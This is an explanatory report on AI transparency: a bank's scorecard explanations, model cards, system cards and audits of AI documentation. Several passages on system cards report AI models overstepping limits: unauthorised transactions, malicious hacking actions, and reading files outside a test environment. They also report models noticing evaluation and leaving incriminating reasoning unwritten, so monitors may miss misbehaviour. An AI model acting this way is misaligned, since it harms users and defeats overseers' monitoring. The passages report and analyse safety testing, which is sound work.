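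| Operation and monitoring | Compare letters with the log; follow complaints and overrulings | Compliance staff |
| Continuous validation and re-evaluation | Repeat the tests after changes | Product manager |
| Retirement | Keep old versions so that staff can explain past decisions | Compliance staff |

Senior managers have overall responsibility, and the ICO suggests that they and the compliance team should expect assurances from the product manager. Comparing letters with the log is probably the most important job in the table, because the error in the bank's earlier letter arose after scoring, when an officer supplied his own reason.

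For several stages, TS 6254 covers the explainability component separately from how explainability helps with the rest of the work. Developers have to test whether the officer's screen shows the right contributions, but they can also use those contributions to find faults in the scorecard. If the system read a blank start date as 1900, an applicant in 2026 would appear to have spent 126 years in the job, and a developer would notice at once that her contribution for job tenure was +600.

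### Testing accuracy and comprehension

The bank can test the letters' accuracy automatically. For each refusal, a program recalculates the contributions and checks that the letter names the largest negative one. It then puts the repayment target from the letter into the formula and checks that the score reaches 500. With a formula this simple, every letter should pass. If the bank used a neural network and a post hoc explanation method, it would have to decide in advance how many errors to tolerate.

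Comprehension requires people. The bank could show the letter to 200 people with backgrounds like those of its applicants, let them keep it in front of them, and ask:

1. What was the main reason for the refusal?
2. Would the applicant have passed with repayments of £700 a month and the same income and job?
3. Would a pay rise of £2,000 have been enough?
4. Has the bank promised to lend if she reduces her repayments to £815?
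5. Whom should she contact for a review?

The answer to the second question is yes, and the answer to the fourth is no. The correct answer to the third is that the letter does not say, so this question helps identify readers who read too much into the letter. Asking people whether they found the letter clear would be less useful, because they might say yes and still misunderstand it.

The plan should set a pass mark before the test. The bank might require at least 80% of readers to answer four or more questions correctly, and at least 80% to get the main reason right. It could report results separately for people who read English less easily. If a group fails, the bank rewrites the letter and tests it on new readers.

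The bank chose the 80% figure itself, and its reliability depends on the number of readers. If 32 out of 40 people pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. If 160 out of 200 pass, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%.

Officers need a different test. The bank could give them the formula and ten files with the scores hidden, then ask which applicants pass. This would test simulatability directly, and the planted errors would show whether officers check the inputs.

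### Delivery and later changes

Under the ICO's draft, an organisation must explain how people can contest an automated decision, give their side and ask for a human review. The draft recommends, but does not require, giving this explanation when the organisation tells them the decision. The organisation must act on a request within one month, or up to three if the request is complex. The reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome. Routine spot checks do not count as human review here, because the affected person has not asked for them.

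These rules may not apply as long as officers contribute meaningfully to each refusal. But the bank could be unable to argue this if an officer approves every refusal without looking, so its plan might as well meet the rules from the start.

A change to the model can make a past explanation wrong. Suppose the bank raises the multiplier for debt from 3 to 4. An applicant who followed her letter and cut her ratio to 28% would then score 478, and the bank would refuse her again. The plan should say whether the bank will honour earlier targets for a time or warn people that they have expired. The ICO recommends tracking each version of the model so that staff can explain why its decisions might differ from those of an earlier or later version.

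Explanations can also change even if the model stays the same. Suppose poorer people start applying, and the averages become £34,000, 40% and four years. The average score drops to 468. The applicant still scores 455, but her income now contributes +2 instead of −10, because she earns more than the new average. The bank should date the averages it uses and recalculate them on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, two officers could give her opposite accounts of her income on the same day.

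### A chatbot built on a supplier's model

Suppose the bank adds a chatbot that answers questions about loans, using a large language model accessed through a supplier's online service. The bank cannot see how the model works, so it has no formula to show an auditor. The bank can ask the chatbot why it gave an answer, but the reply is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer.

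According to the ICO, the bank has primary responsibility for explanations even when another company supplies the system. The ICO also notes that an organisation may need another model alongside an off-the-shelf system that is not inherently explainable. For questions about scores, the bank can use its existing scorecard. The chatbot can collect the applicant's figures, send them to the scorecard, and repeat the result and reasons it returns. The bank could then explain the 455 exactly, though it would still have to check that the chatbot passed the figures on correctly.

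For other answers, the plan can document what the bank controls: the instructions it gave the model, the lending documents the chatbot may consult, the filters on its answers, and the logs. For an answer about early repayment fees, the bank could show the applicant the passage the chatbot retrieved. This would let her check the answer, but it would not prove that the model relied on that passage.

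The bank can also test the chatbot from outside by changing one detail at a time. The bank might ask whether an applicant should apply, first with a debt ratio of 45% and then with 28%, and repeat each question in 20 different wordings. The answers should change with the debt ratio and stay the same if only the applicant's name changes. These tests show only how the chatbot behaves on the questions the bank tried, not how the model works inside.

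The bank depends on its supplier for the rest. Its contract should require the supplier to provide documentation of the model's limits, evidence from the supplier's own tests and notice of updates. The bank should rerun its test questions after every update, because the supplier can change the model without the bank changing anything. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* reports that the ICO plans to publish a resource on transparency for organisations that buy off-the-shelf products.

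The comprehension test also changes because there is no fixed letter to show people. The bank can have testers hold their own conversations with the chatbot and then ask them what they believe, most importantly whether they think the bank has approved their loan. If the chatbot has told someone with a score of 455 that she will probably qualify, the plan should name the person who will contact her and correct the mistake.

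## What do model cards and system cards contain?

When the bank asks a supplier for documentation, it will probably receive a model card or a system card. The model card is the older form. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- to two-page record that developers would publish with each trained model. They objected that people were discovering models' faults only after the models were in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

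### The original nine sections

Suppose the bank lets people apply for loans by phone. To check their identity, it uses a vendor's model that compares a selfie with the applicant's passport photo. A card with the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed might look like this:

| Section | Possible entry for the passport check |
|---|---|
| Model details | Neural network, version 4, May 2026; address for questions |
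| Intended use | Confirming that an applicant is the person in the passport; not for finding a face in a crowd |
| Factors | Skin type, age, phone camera, lighting |
| Metrics | Share of genuine applicants rejected, and share of impostors accepted |
| Evaluation data | Selfies and passports of 1,000 genuine applicants, and why the vendor chose them |
| Training data | Proprietary; share of photos from each group |
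| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | A wrong rejection can delay or prevent a loan |
| Caveats and recommendations | Few people over 60 in the test; staff should review rejections |

Under "factors", the vendor lists what could affect the model's performance and which of these factors it tested, and explains any difference between the two lists. For example, if the vendor knows that skin type matters but its test photos aren't labeled by skin type, it should say so in the card.

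The requirements for training data are weaker than those for evaluation data. Ideally, a card would describe both equally fully, but Mitchell and colleagues accept basic facts about the mix of groups in the training data if the data are proprietary. They want the evaluation data to include public datasets so that outsiders can run their own tests.

The intended readers of a model card include developers comparing models, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to "pursue remedies".

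### What an average hides

Suppose the vendor's model wrongly rejects 50 of the 1,000 genuine applicants in the test. A card that reported only this 5% error rate would leave out the most important result:

| | People tested | Wrongly rejected | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 3.8–6.5% |
| Group A | 900 | 27 | 3% | 2.1–4.3% |
| Group B | 100 | 23 | 23% | 15.8–32.2% |

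People in group B are almost eight times as likely to be rejected by mistake. The average is close to group A's rate because nine out of ten people in the test belong to group A. If 40% of the bank's real applicants belonged to group B, the overall error rate would be 11%, more than double the figure on the card.

The intervals show how far each rate could be off by chance. A method that produces 95% intervals captures the true rate in about 95 out of 100 such tests. The table uses the Wilson method, where *p* is the error rate, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96:

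(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Group B's interval is wide because the group contains only 100 people, but even its lower end is far above group A's upper end, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the vendor had tested 13 people from group B and rejected three, the rate would still be 23%, but the interval would run from about 8% to 50%. A reader who saw only "23%" could not tell whether the evidence was strong or weak. The interval around the 5% average does not show the gap between groups either, because it measures only uncertainty about the average.

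Mitchell and colleagues also ask for results for combinations of groups. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which a Black woman accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges reasoned that the company hired both women and Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men in factory jobs, so separate figures for race and sex would have hidden the problem.

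Such combinations quickly leave few people in each group. If group B included 20 people over 60 and the model rejected nine of them, the rejection rate would be 45%, with a confidence interval of about 26% to 66%. The vendor would need to test more people over 60 in group B to estimate their rejection rate more precisely.

A less strict model rejects fewer genuine applicants but accepts more impostors. The card should therefore give the rates of both errors, the threshold the vendor chose, and the reasons for that choice. For digital cards, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a slider that shows the results at different thresholds.

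"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a model that detects smiles in photos of celebrities. The model often classified older men as smiling when they were not, and it missed a larger share of real smiles among men than among women. The card gives four error rates with confidence intervals. It lists skin type as a reported source of disproportionate errors, but doesn't break down the results by skin type because the photos lacked those labels. Higher error rates for darker-skinned people, like those Buolamwini found, could therefore have gone unnoticed.

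"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also uses the example of a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed poorly on terms such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth did much better. Because an old card can be wrong about the current model, the paper recommends updating the card with each release.

The format's main weakness is that the developer writes the card. The passport vendor could merge groups A and B or test only well-lit photos. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's integrity, and also recommend outside audits and adversarial testing.

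### Datasheets and FactSheets

A datasheet explains a dataset's purpose, contents, collection process and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results.

Datasheets are mainly for people deciding whether to use a dataset, though *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that they can also help policymakers, consumer advocates and people whose data is included. If the data is about people, the datasheet should state whether it identifies groups, such as by gender or race, and whether it came from the people themselves or from third parties. A datasheet for the vendor's training photos could show that only a few came from group B, which might explain the 23%.

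IBM's FactSheets describe an AI service as sold to customers. The provider completes a FactSheet covering the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) models the format on the declarations of conformity that suppliers in many industries issue about their own products.

The difference between a model and a service matters because a service can combine many models, as *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) points out. The vendor's identity check might use one model to find the face, another to compare it with the passport, and a third to detect someone holding up a photograph. If each model wrongly rejected 3% of genuine applicants, independently of the others, the service would wrongly reject almost 9%. Each model's card would correctly show 3%, and the bank would have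 to work out the combined rate itself.

### When the model has no fixed use

The passport check performs one task, so the vendor knows which errors and groups to test. A large language model might draft letters, write software or operate a web browser, and no single error rate covers all these tasks. Developers of such models therefore report results from many tests of what the model can do, how it behaves and how well their safeguards work. The leading developers now publish these results in system cards far longer than two pages.

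Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two have identical weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, but different filters. Fable is for general use, and its filters block certain requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters and is available to vetted users. Anthropic states which of the two it used in each test, because a test of the weights alone would not show what a Fable user can obtain.

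OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later. The two cards cover similar ground:

| Subject | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 40 pages, from software engineering to protein design | Medical questions, factual errors, and dangerous skills such as hacking |
| Harmful requests | Single requests and long conversations; child safety, self-harm and bias | Similar tests, with separate ones for users under 18 |
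| Alignment, or whether the model acts as intended | 49 pages, including tests of honesty and of the ability to evade safeguards | Obeying restrictions, deceiving users, and behaviour in simulated work |
| Safeguards | Filters, attempts to defeat them, and their false alarms | Resistance to manipulation; monitoring of models that use tools |
| Outside testing | METR, a research organisation, and others | UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, and the companies Apollo Research and Gray Swan |
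| Training data | Less than a page | One sentence |

Anthropic also devotes 27 pages to the welfare of the model itself.

### How to read the results

Some of these tests are relevant to ordinary customers. OpenAI placed Astra in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, and in 4.3% when it was given the default policy on when to ask for approval. A bank that plans to let an AI agent move money needs this figure more than most of the others. However, OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so the rate does not predict how often this would happen in everyday use.

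OpenAI also tried to forecast how Astra would behave as a programming assistant. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra write the rest. A language model simulated the software tools, and an automated monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times.

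To check the simulation, OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated endings and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant it could not tell them apart, so the simulation was fairly realistic. The comparison between the two models has another weakness, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour from their written reasoning, and its card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop from 73 to 34 could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour rather than Astra behaving better.

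UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when the rules more clearly excluded it. The Wilson interval for the second rate is about 0.1% to 1.4%, but this accounts only for chance. Astra often considered whether the exercise was simulated, and UK AISI could not yet say how much this affected its actions.

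Apollo had only three days for its tests, and at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it was being evaluated. For these two reasons, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but also used outside evaluators. One of them saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and included it in the card.

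These cards contain little on error rates for different groups of people, which were central to the original proposal. Anthropic's contents list shows seven pages on bias and integrity, including political even-handedness and a social bias benchmark, as well as separate scores for performance across languages. OpenAI reports separate results for users under 18. The bank could not learn from either set of results whether its chatbot more often misunderstands applicants who write poor English.

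The judgements about severe risk are also hard to check. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of "functionally replacing" rare experts in biological and chemical weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's next card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the newer model also falls short but asks what result would have crossed the threshold. His criticism is fair, because without a limit set in advance, an outsider can repeat a test and still not know whether the model passed.

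### What the developers leave out

Anthropic describes its training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also describes its web crawler and some data-cleaning methods. OpenAI reports only that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Neither description names a dataset or gives the amount of data or computation used.

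These omissions are not new. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 news item on Anthropic's previous models, listed their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the November card's training summary. Regulators may know more, because the EU's Model Documentation Form includes computation figures that suppliers do not have to publish.

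Google spreads this information across several documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index page, describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated its models. The company assesses severe risks in separate reports, and in the one on Gemini 3 Pro it calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the training data for the same model family. However, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, an outside assessment, gave Google no points for disclosing which of its products supplied user data for training.

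Some cards also depend on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's August 2026 card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, lists hallucinations, occasional slowness, and a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 in some fields and January 2025 in others. It refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on limitations and for acceptable uses. This avoids repetition, but readers have to trust that the older limitations still apply. When Google said it would publish fuller safety reports only once per model family, Fortune reported an expert's warning that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the model they come from.

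### Readers and revisions

Google wrote its cards partly for developers. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind hopes that more detail on data and intended uses will help them build on the model responsibly. The longer system cards serve several kinds of reader. A safety researcher may want all 49 pages on alignment, while the bank needs the results on unauthorised transactions and manipulation. The general public may read only a summary, such as the seven-point safety overview of Astra that OpenAI published as a separate page.

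Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that much of a system card has to be there in case something goes wrong, even if it contains exactly what one would expect. Such passages create a record for investigators, and he tries to skip them.

The order of the contents also varies. OpenAI's Astra card assessed the most dangerous capabilities in chapter 10, which begins on page 71. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) put its assessment of them near the front. This makes the cards harder to compare than two-page cards that all follow the same nine headings.

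A card can also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September 2026. It corrected medical test scores after finding an error in the test setup, clarified the limits of its alignment tests, and removed a chart it considered confusing. The change log lists these revisions. A bank that relied on the original medical scores would still need to check the card again, so its records should include the date of the version it read.

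### Why a card cannot explain one output

Suppose the passport check rejects a genuine applicant from group B. She can learn from the model card that the model rejects 23% of genuine people in her group, but not whether her selfie failed because of the lighting, her phone's camera, or her features. To find that out, the bank would have to examine her photos and test what changes the result.

The card also doesn't directly show the chance that a rejection is wrong, because that depends on the number of impostors. Suppose 1,000 people from group B use the check, and the model catches all ten impostors among them. It would also reject about 228 of the 990 genuine applicants, so about 96% of its rejections would be wrong, even though the error rate on the card is 23%. That 96% figure could help her argue for a manual review, the kind of remedy Mitchell and colleagues had in mind.

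The other documents have similar limits:

| Document | What the bank could learn | What it could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | How many training photos came from group B | How often the model fails on group B |
| Model card | How often the model wrongly rejects people in group B | Why it rejected this applicant |
| FactSheet | How the vendor tested the complete identity check | Whether bank staff review rejections properly |
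| System card | How often the language model obeyed malicious instructions in tests | Why the chatbot told one applicant that she would qualify |

### Cards that software can read

A bank with 200 models can't easily search 200 written cards. *Metadata Representations for Queryable ML Model Zoos* (2022) notes that the question-and-answer format of model cards and datasheets is hard for software to process and retrieve. Machine-readable formats put the same information into labelled fields.

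Two of these formats were created to list the components of a software product, so that a company can quickly check whether it uses one with a known fault. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, now has a section for model cards. For each performance figure, it can record the metric, its value, the group it applies to, and the lower and upper bounds of its confidence interval. The passport vendor could enter a false rejection rate of 0.23 for group B, with bounds of 0.158 and 0.322. The bank could then search all its models for any group with an error rate above 10%.

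SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has an AI profile with fields for limitations, performance metrics, decision thresholds and methods of explaining the model's results. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, is closer to a datasheet. It describes a dataset's files, structure and licence in a form that search engines and machine-learning tools can read.

These formats make missing information easier to find, but not false information. Software can detect that a metric has no interval, but not that the vendor tested only well-lit photos. Many fields are optional, so a valid file can be almost empty, as with NIST's draft template. The explanation field could name a method without showing that it gives accurate reasons.

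### Cards drafted by language models

Developers can also use software to write the cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) lists tools for this, including ChatGPT for brainstorming a model's limitations and a web application from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) uses language models to extract facts from existing documentation, such as a dataset's purpose, funding, contributors and recommended uses, and to infer the task the dataset was designed for.

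Extraction is the safest of these uses, because a reviewer can compare each fact with the original text. Checking an inference takes more judgement, and a brainstormed limitation is only a suggestion until somebody tests it. For the passport vendor, ChatGPT might generate the generally true warning that poor lighting can affect face recognition, but finding the 23% error rate in group B would require test results.

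Small error rates also add up over a whole card. Suppose a card contains 40 facts and a language model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The average card would contain two errors, and only about 13% of cards would have none. At 99% accuracy, about one card in three would contain at least one error. The vendor could reduce the risk by having the model quote the source passage for every entry and having a person check each quotation.

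Language models now also help produce and check the findings in the cards. OpenAI used them to simulate tools and flag misbehaviour in its Astra tests, and the alignment chapter of Anthropic's card contains a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". A reviewer who checks only a card's wording would miss any mistake a model made when labelling the test results. To catch it, someone has to label a sample of the same results by hand and compare the labels.

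## How complete and accurate is published AI documentation?

A vendor's model card can fail its readers in four ways. The table illustrates each one with the bank's passport check, which wrongly rejects 23% of genuine applicants in group B.

| Failing | What the card gives for group B | How the bank could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No error rate | Read the card |
| Vague | "Performs well across skin types" | Ask what result would prove the claim wrong |
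| Out of date | 8%, which was right for version 3, though the bank uses version 4 | Compare the version in the card with the one in use |
| False | 3%, though the vendor measured 23% | Test the model or inspect the vendor's records |

Nearly all published audits consist of reading documents, so they provide plenty of evidence about missing information and some about vague information. They provide very little about outdated or false information, because a reader cannot tell from the document alone whether a reported figure is accurate.

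### Empty sections in model cards

The largest audit is now four years old. For *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of them. That is only about 43%, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program then searched each card for keywords to see which sections the developer had filled in:

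| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers of popular models wrote longer model cards, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for all cards. More than half of the top 100 cards still had no evaluation section.

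Even completed sections may contain little information. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections contained results when the researchers sorted the text by theme. By that measure, roughly 4% of all cards had an evaluation section that reported the model's performance. Most of these results were averages over a whole test set, which can hide a problem like the one in group B. Software automatically generated about 85% of the environmental sections, so the share of cards with such a section partly reflects which tools developers used.

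A later audit, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), graded 100 Hugging Face cards by how fully they covered each topic. More than 90% included evaluation metrics. That is about six times the 2022 figure, but the difference is not reliable evidence of improvement because the later sample is tiny and the two audits detected the information in different ways. Only about 20% of the cards covered interpretability, so a buyer could not learn from the others how far anyone can understand the model's decisions.

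Sample choice matters in all such studies. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compares AI ethics guidelines with ten model cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models trending on Hugging Face. Such a sample can show what careful developers leave out, but not how common the omissions are.

### An experiment with 42 new cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. They picked 42 fairly popular models whose cards were missing or no longer than 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the average length was almost 600 words. The team added 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the week after, and compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

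Downloads can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the cards, so the researchers also tracked 92 similar models that they left alone. They estimated the effect of the cards as a difference between two differences:

effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in models without them)

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and by 2.4% for the others, so the estimated effect was slightly negative. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly.

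*What's documented in AI?* suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. That explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after both uploads, and would have affected the comparison models too. The larger batch showed no effect and the smaller one showed a large increase, so the experiment does not establish whether cards raise downloads. Downloads also don't show whether anyone read the cards.

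### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has audited companies that build *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its training data.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies submitted reports that answered each indicator, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each report separately, then settled their disagreements, which affected 138 of the 1,300 scores, by discussion. Each company then saw its draft score and could clarify or add to its answers, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

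| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' searches |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies' reports, and searches for the other six |

According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the lowest score in the index's first edition was 12. In 2025, Midjourney and xAI tied for the lowest score, 14, while IBM had the highest, 95.

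Mean transparency scores rose and then fell sharply, but they are hard to compare across editions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition but had companies write their own reports. The companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in these reports, so much of the increase came from companies disclosing information because the researchers asked for it.

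In 2025 the indicators changed too. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. They also made several harder to meet. For example, a company could previously earn a point by listing broad capabilities such as "text generation", but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The 17-point fall could therefore reflect greater secrecy, a stricter test or a different group of companies. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and seven of them scored lower, so the change in companies does not explain the whole fall. Those seven lower scores could still reflect greater secrecy, a stricter test or both.

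Companies' individual answers are better evidence than their scores because they don't depend on how strict the scoring was. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company gave that information in 2025. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer disclosed how many.

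### What a low score can mean

A company can lose a point for information it has published if researchers fail to find it. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for information on the six companies that had not submitted reports. The agent found relevant material the researchers had overlooked for an average of 13 indicators per company. It also missed some material, so some information probably escaped both searches.

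Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, partly because they used the reports to publish new information. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. That drop would lower the average score even if the companies' ordinary documentation had not changed.

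Some points are also easier to earn than others. A company can earn one by admitting that it lacks a figure, such as its energy use, and naming the supplier that has it. All 13 companies earned the point for a public change log, which counts as much as a description of the training data detailed enough for someone else to recreate the data.

The results for individual topics are therefore more useful than the totals. On average, companies earned only 15% of the points for disclosing the properties of their training data. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four published risk tests when they released the model. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from questions the model had already seen.

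Documentation of training data was still incomplete in August 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models that anyone can download and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model with the data and training code, which shows that full disclosure is possible.

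### Products built on other companies' models

Many businesses will buy an *AI agent*, a system that uses a model to carry out tasks with limited supervision, such as updating customer records. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used agents, with a cutoff date of 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, including internal test results, outside testing and known incidents. For more than half of these safety entries, the researchers found nothing public:

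| Type of agent | Number | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Agents that operate a web browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Only four agents had their own system card. For the rest, customers have to rely on the card for the underlying model. The platforms' documentation is therefore weakest on what business customers most need to know, which is how an agent behaves with the access they give it. If a bank used a workflow platform to build a loan assistant on OpenAI's model, for example, OpenAI's card would describe how the model behaved in OpenAI's tests, but not what happens when the assistant can open customer files and send emails.

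Staufer and colleagues label empty entries more carefully than most auditors do, writing "none found" when they could not find information and "none" when they confirmed that something did not exist. The distinction matters because a platform's developer may have run safety tests without publishing them. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but companies commented substantively on only four of the 30.

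They read public documents and sometimes tried demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. Their work also shows how vague a disclosure can be. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, disclosed that a security firm had tried to break into its agents but gave neither the methods nor the results.

The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about what agents could do and little about safety. The selection rules and questions have changed substantially since then, so the two editions' percentages cannot show a trend.

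### Safety tests that outsiders cannot check

Vague reporting is a particular problem in frontier system cards, because outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. The standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists what a developer should report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, cover details such as the number of questions, the grading method and the scores of human experts. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

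Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025. They chose unusually detailed reports, so other developers' reports were probably worse. McCaslin and Righetti had helped create STREAM, which came out after all three reports. In most cases, two analysts graded each test separately. The team settled disagreements together and sent its findings to the companies for comment.

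On the criteria counted by Reed and colleagues, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 that applied to its best-described tests, Anthropic's on Claude 4 met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. The companies tended to leave out different information. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each company could improve by copying the others.

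A correct figure can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests that the newer model was no better. But OpenAI had used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. After OpenAI's report, SecureBio, which created the test, recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which format it had used, but it did not warn that the easier format might not distinguish between two strong models.

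Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, readers would interpret a modest improvement over an older model differently if they knew that the new model performs at about expert level.

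Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall simple facts or plan a difficult procedure. Scores on so few questions are also imprecise. If a model answered 23 correctly, or 70%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 83%.

All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers had prompted the model, or a concrete example of a result that would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Mowshowitz's criticism of Anthropic's weapons threshold suggests that the last of these was still missing in November 2026.

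Test results in model cards are hard to compare across developers. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that laboratories often run different tests, and that even when they report the same one, they may use different versions, tools or settings. A bank choosing between two models could see scores of 80% and 75% on the same test and still not know which model did better.

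STREAM covers whether a report contains enough detail for an expert to judge a test. A developer that described its methods in full but copied the wrong score into the report could still do well against it.

### Late, missing and outdated documents

Information that appears after a model's release was absent when the first customers had to decide whether to use it. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Its results appear in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters:

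| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases |
|---|---|
| Safety result matched to a specific model, available by launch | 9 |
| Safety result matched to a specific model, but published later | 22 |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result matched to a specific model | 13 |
| No safety disclosure | 813 |

The companies may have run tests without publishing them. The count also goes back to 2021, so it does not give the rate for current models. Finding out which country's developers disclose more would require a similar count for American companies.

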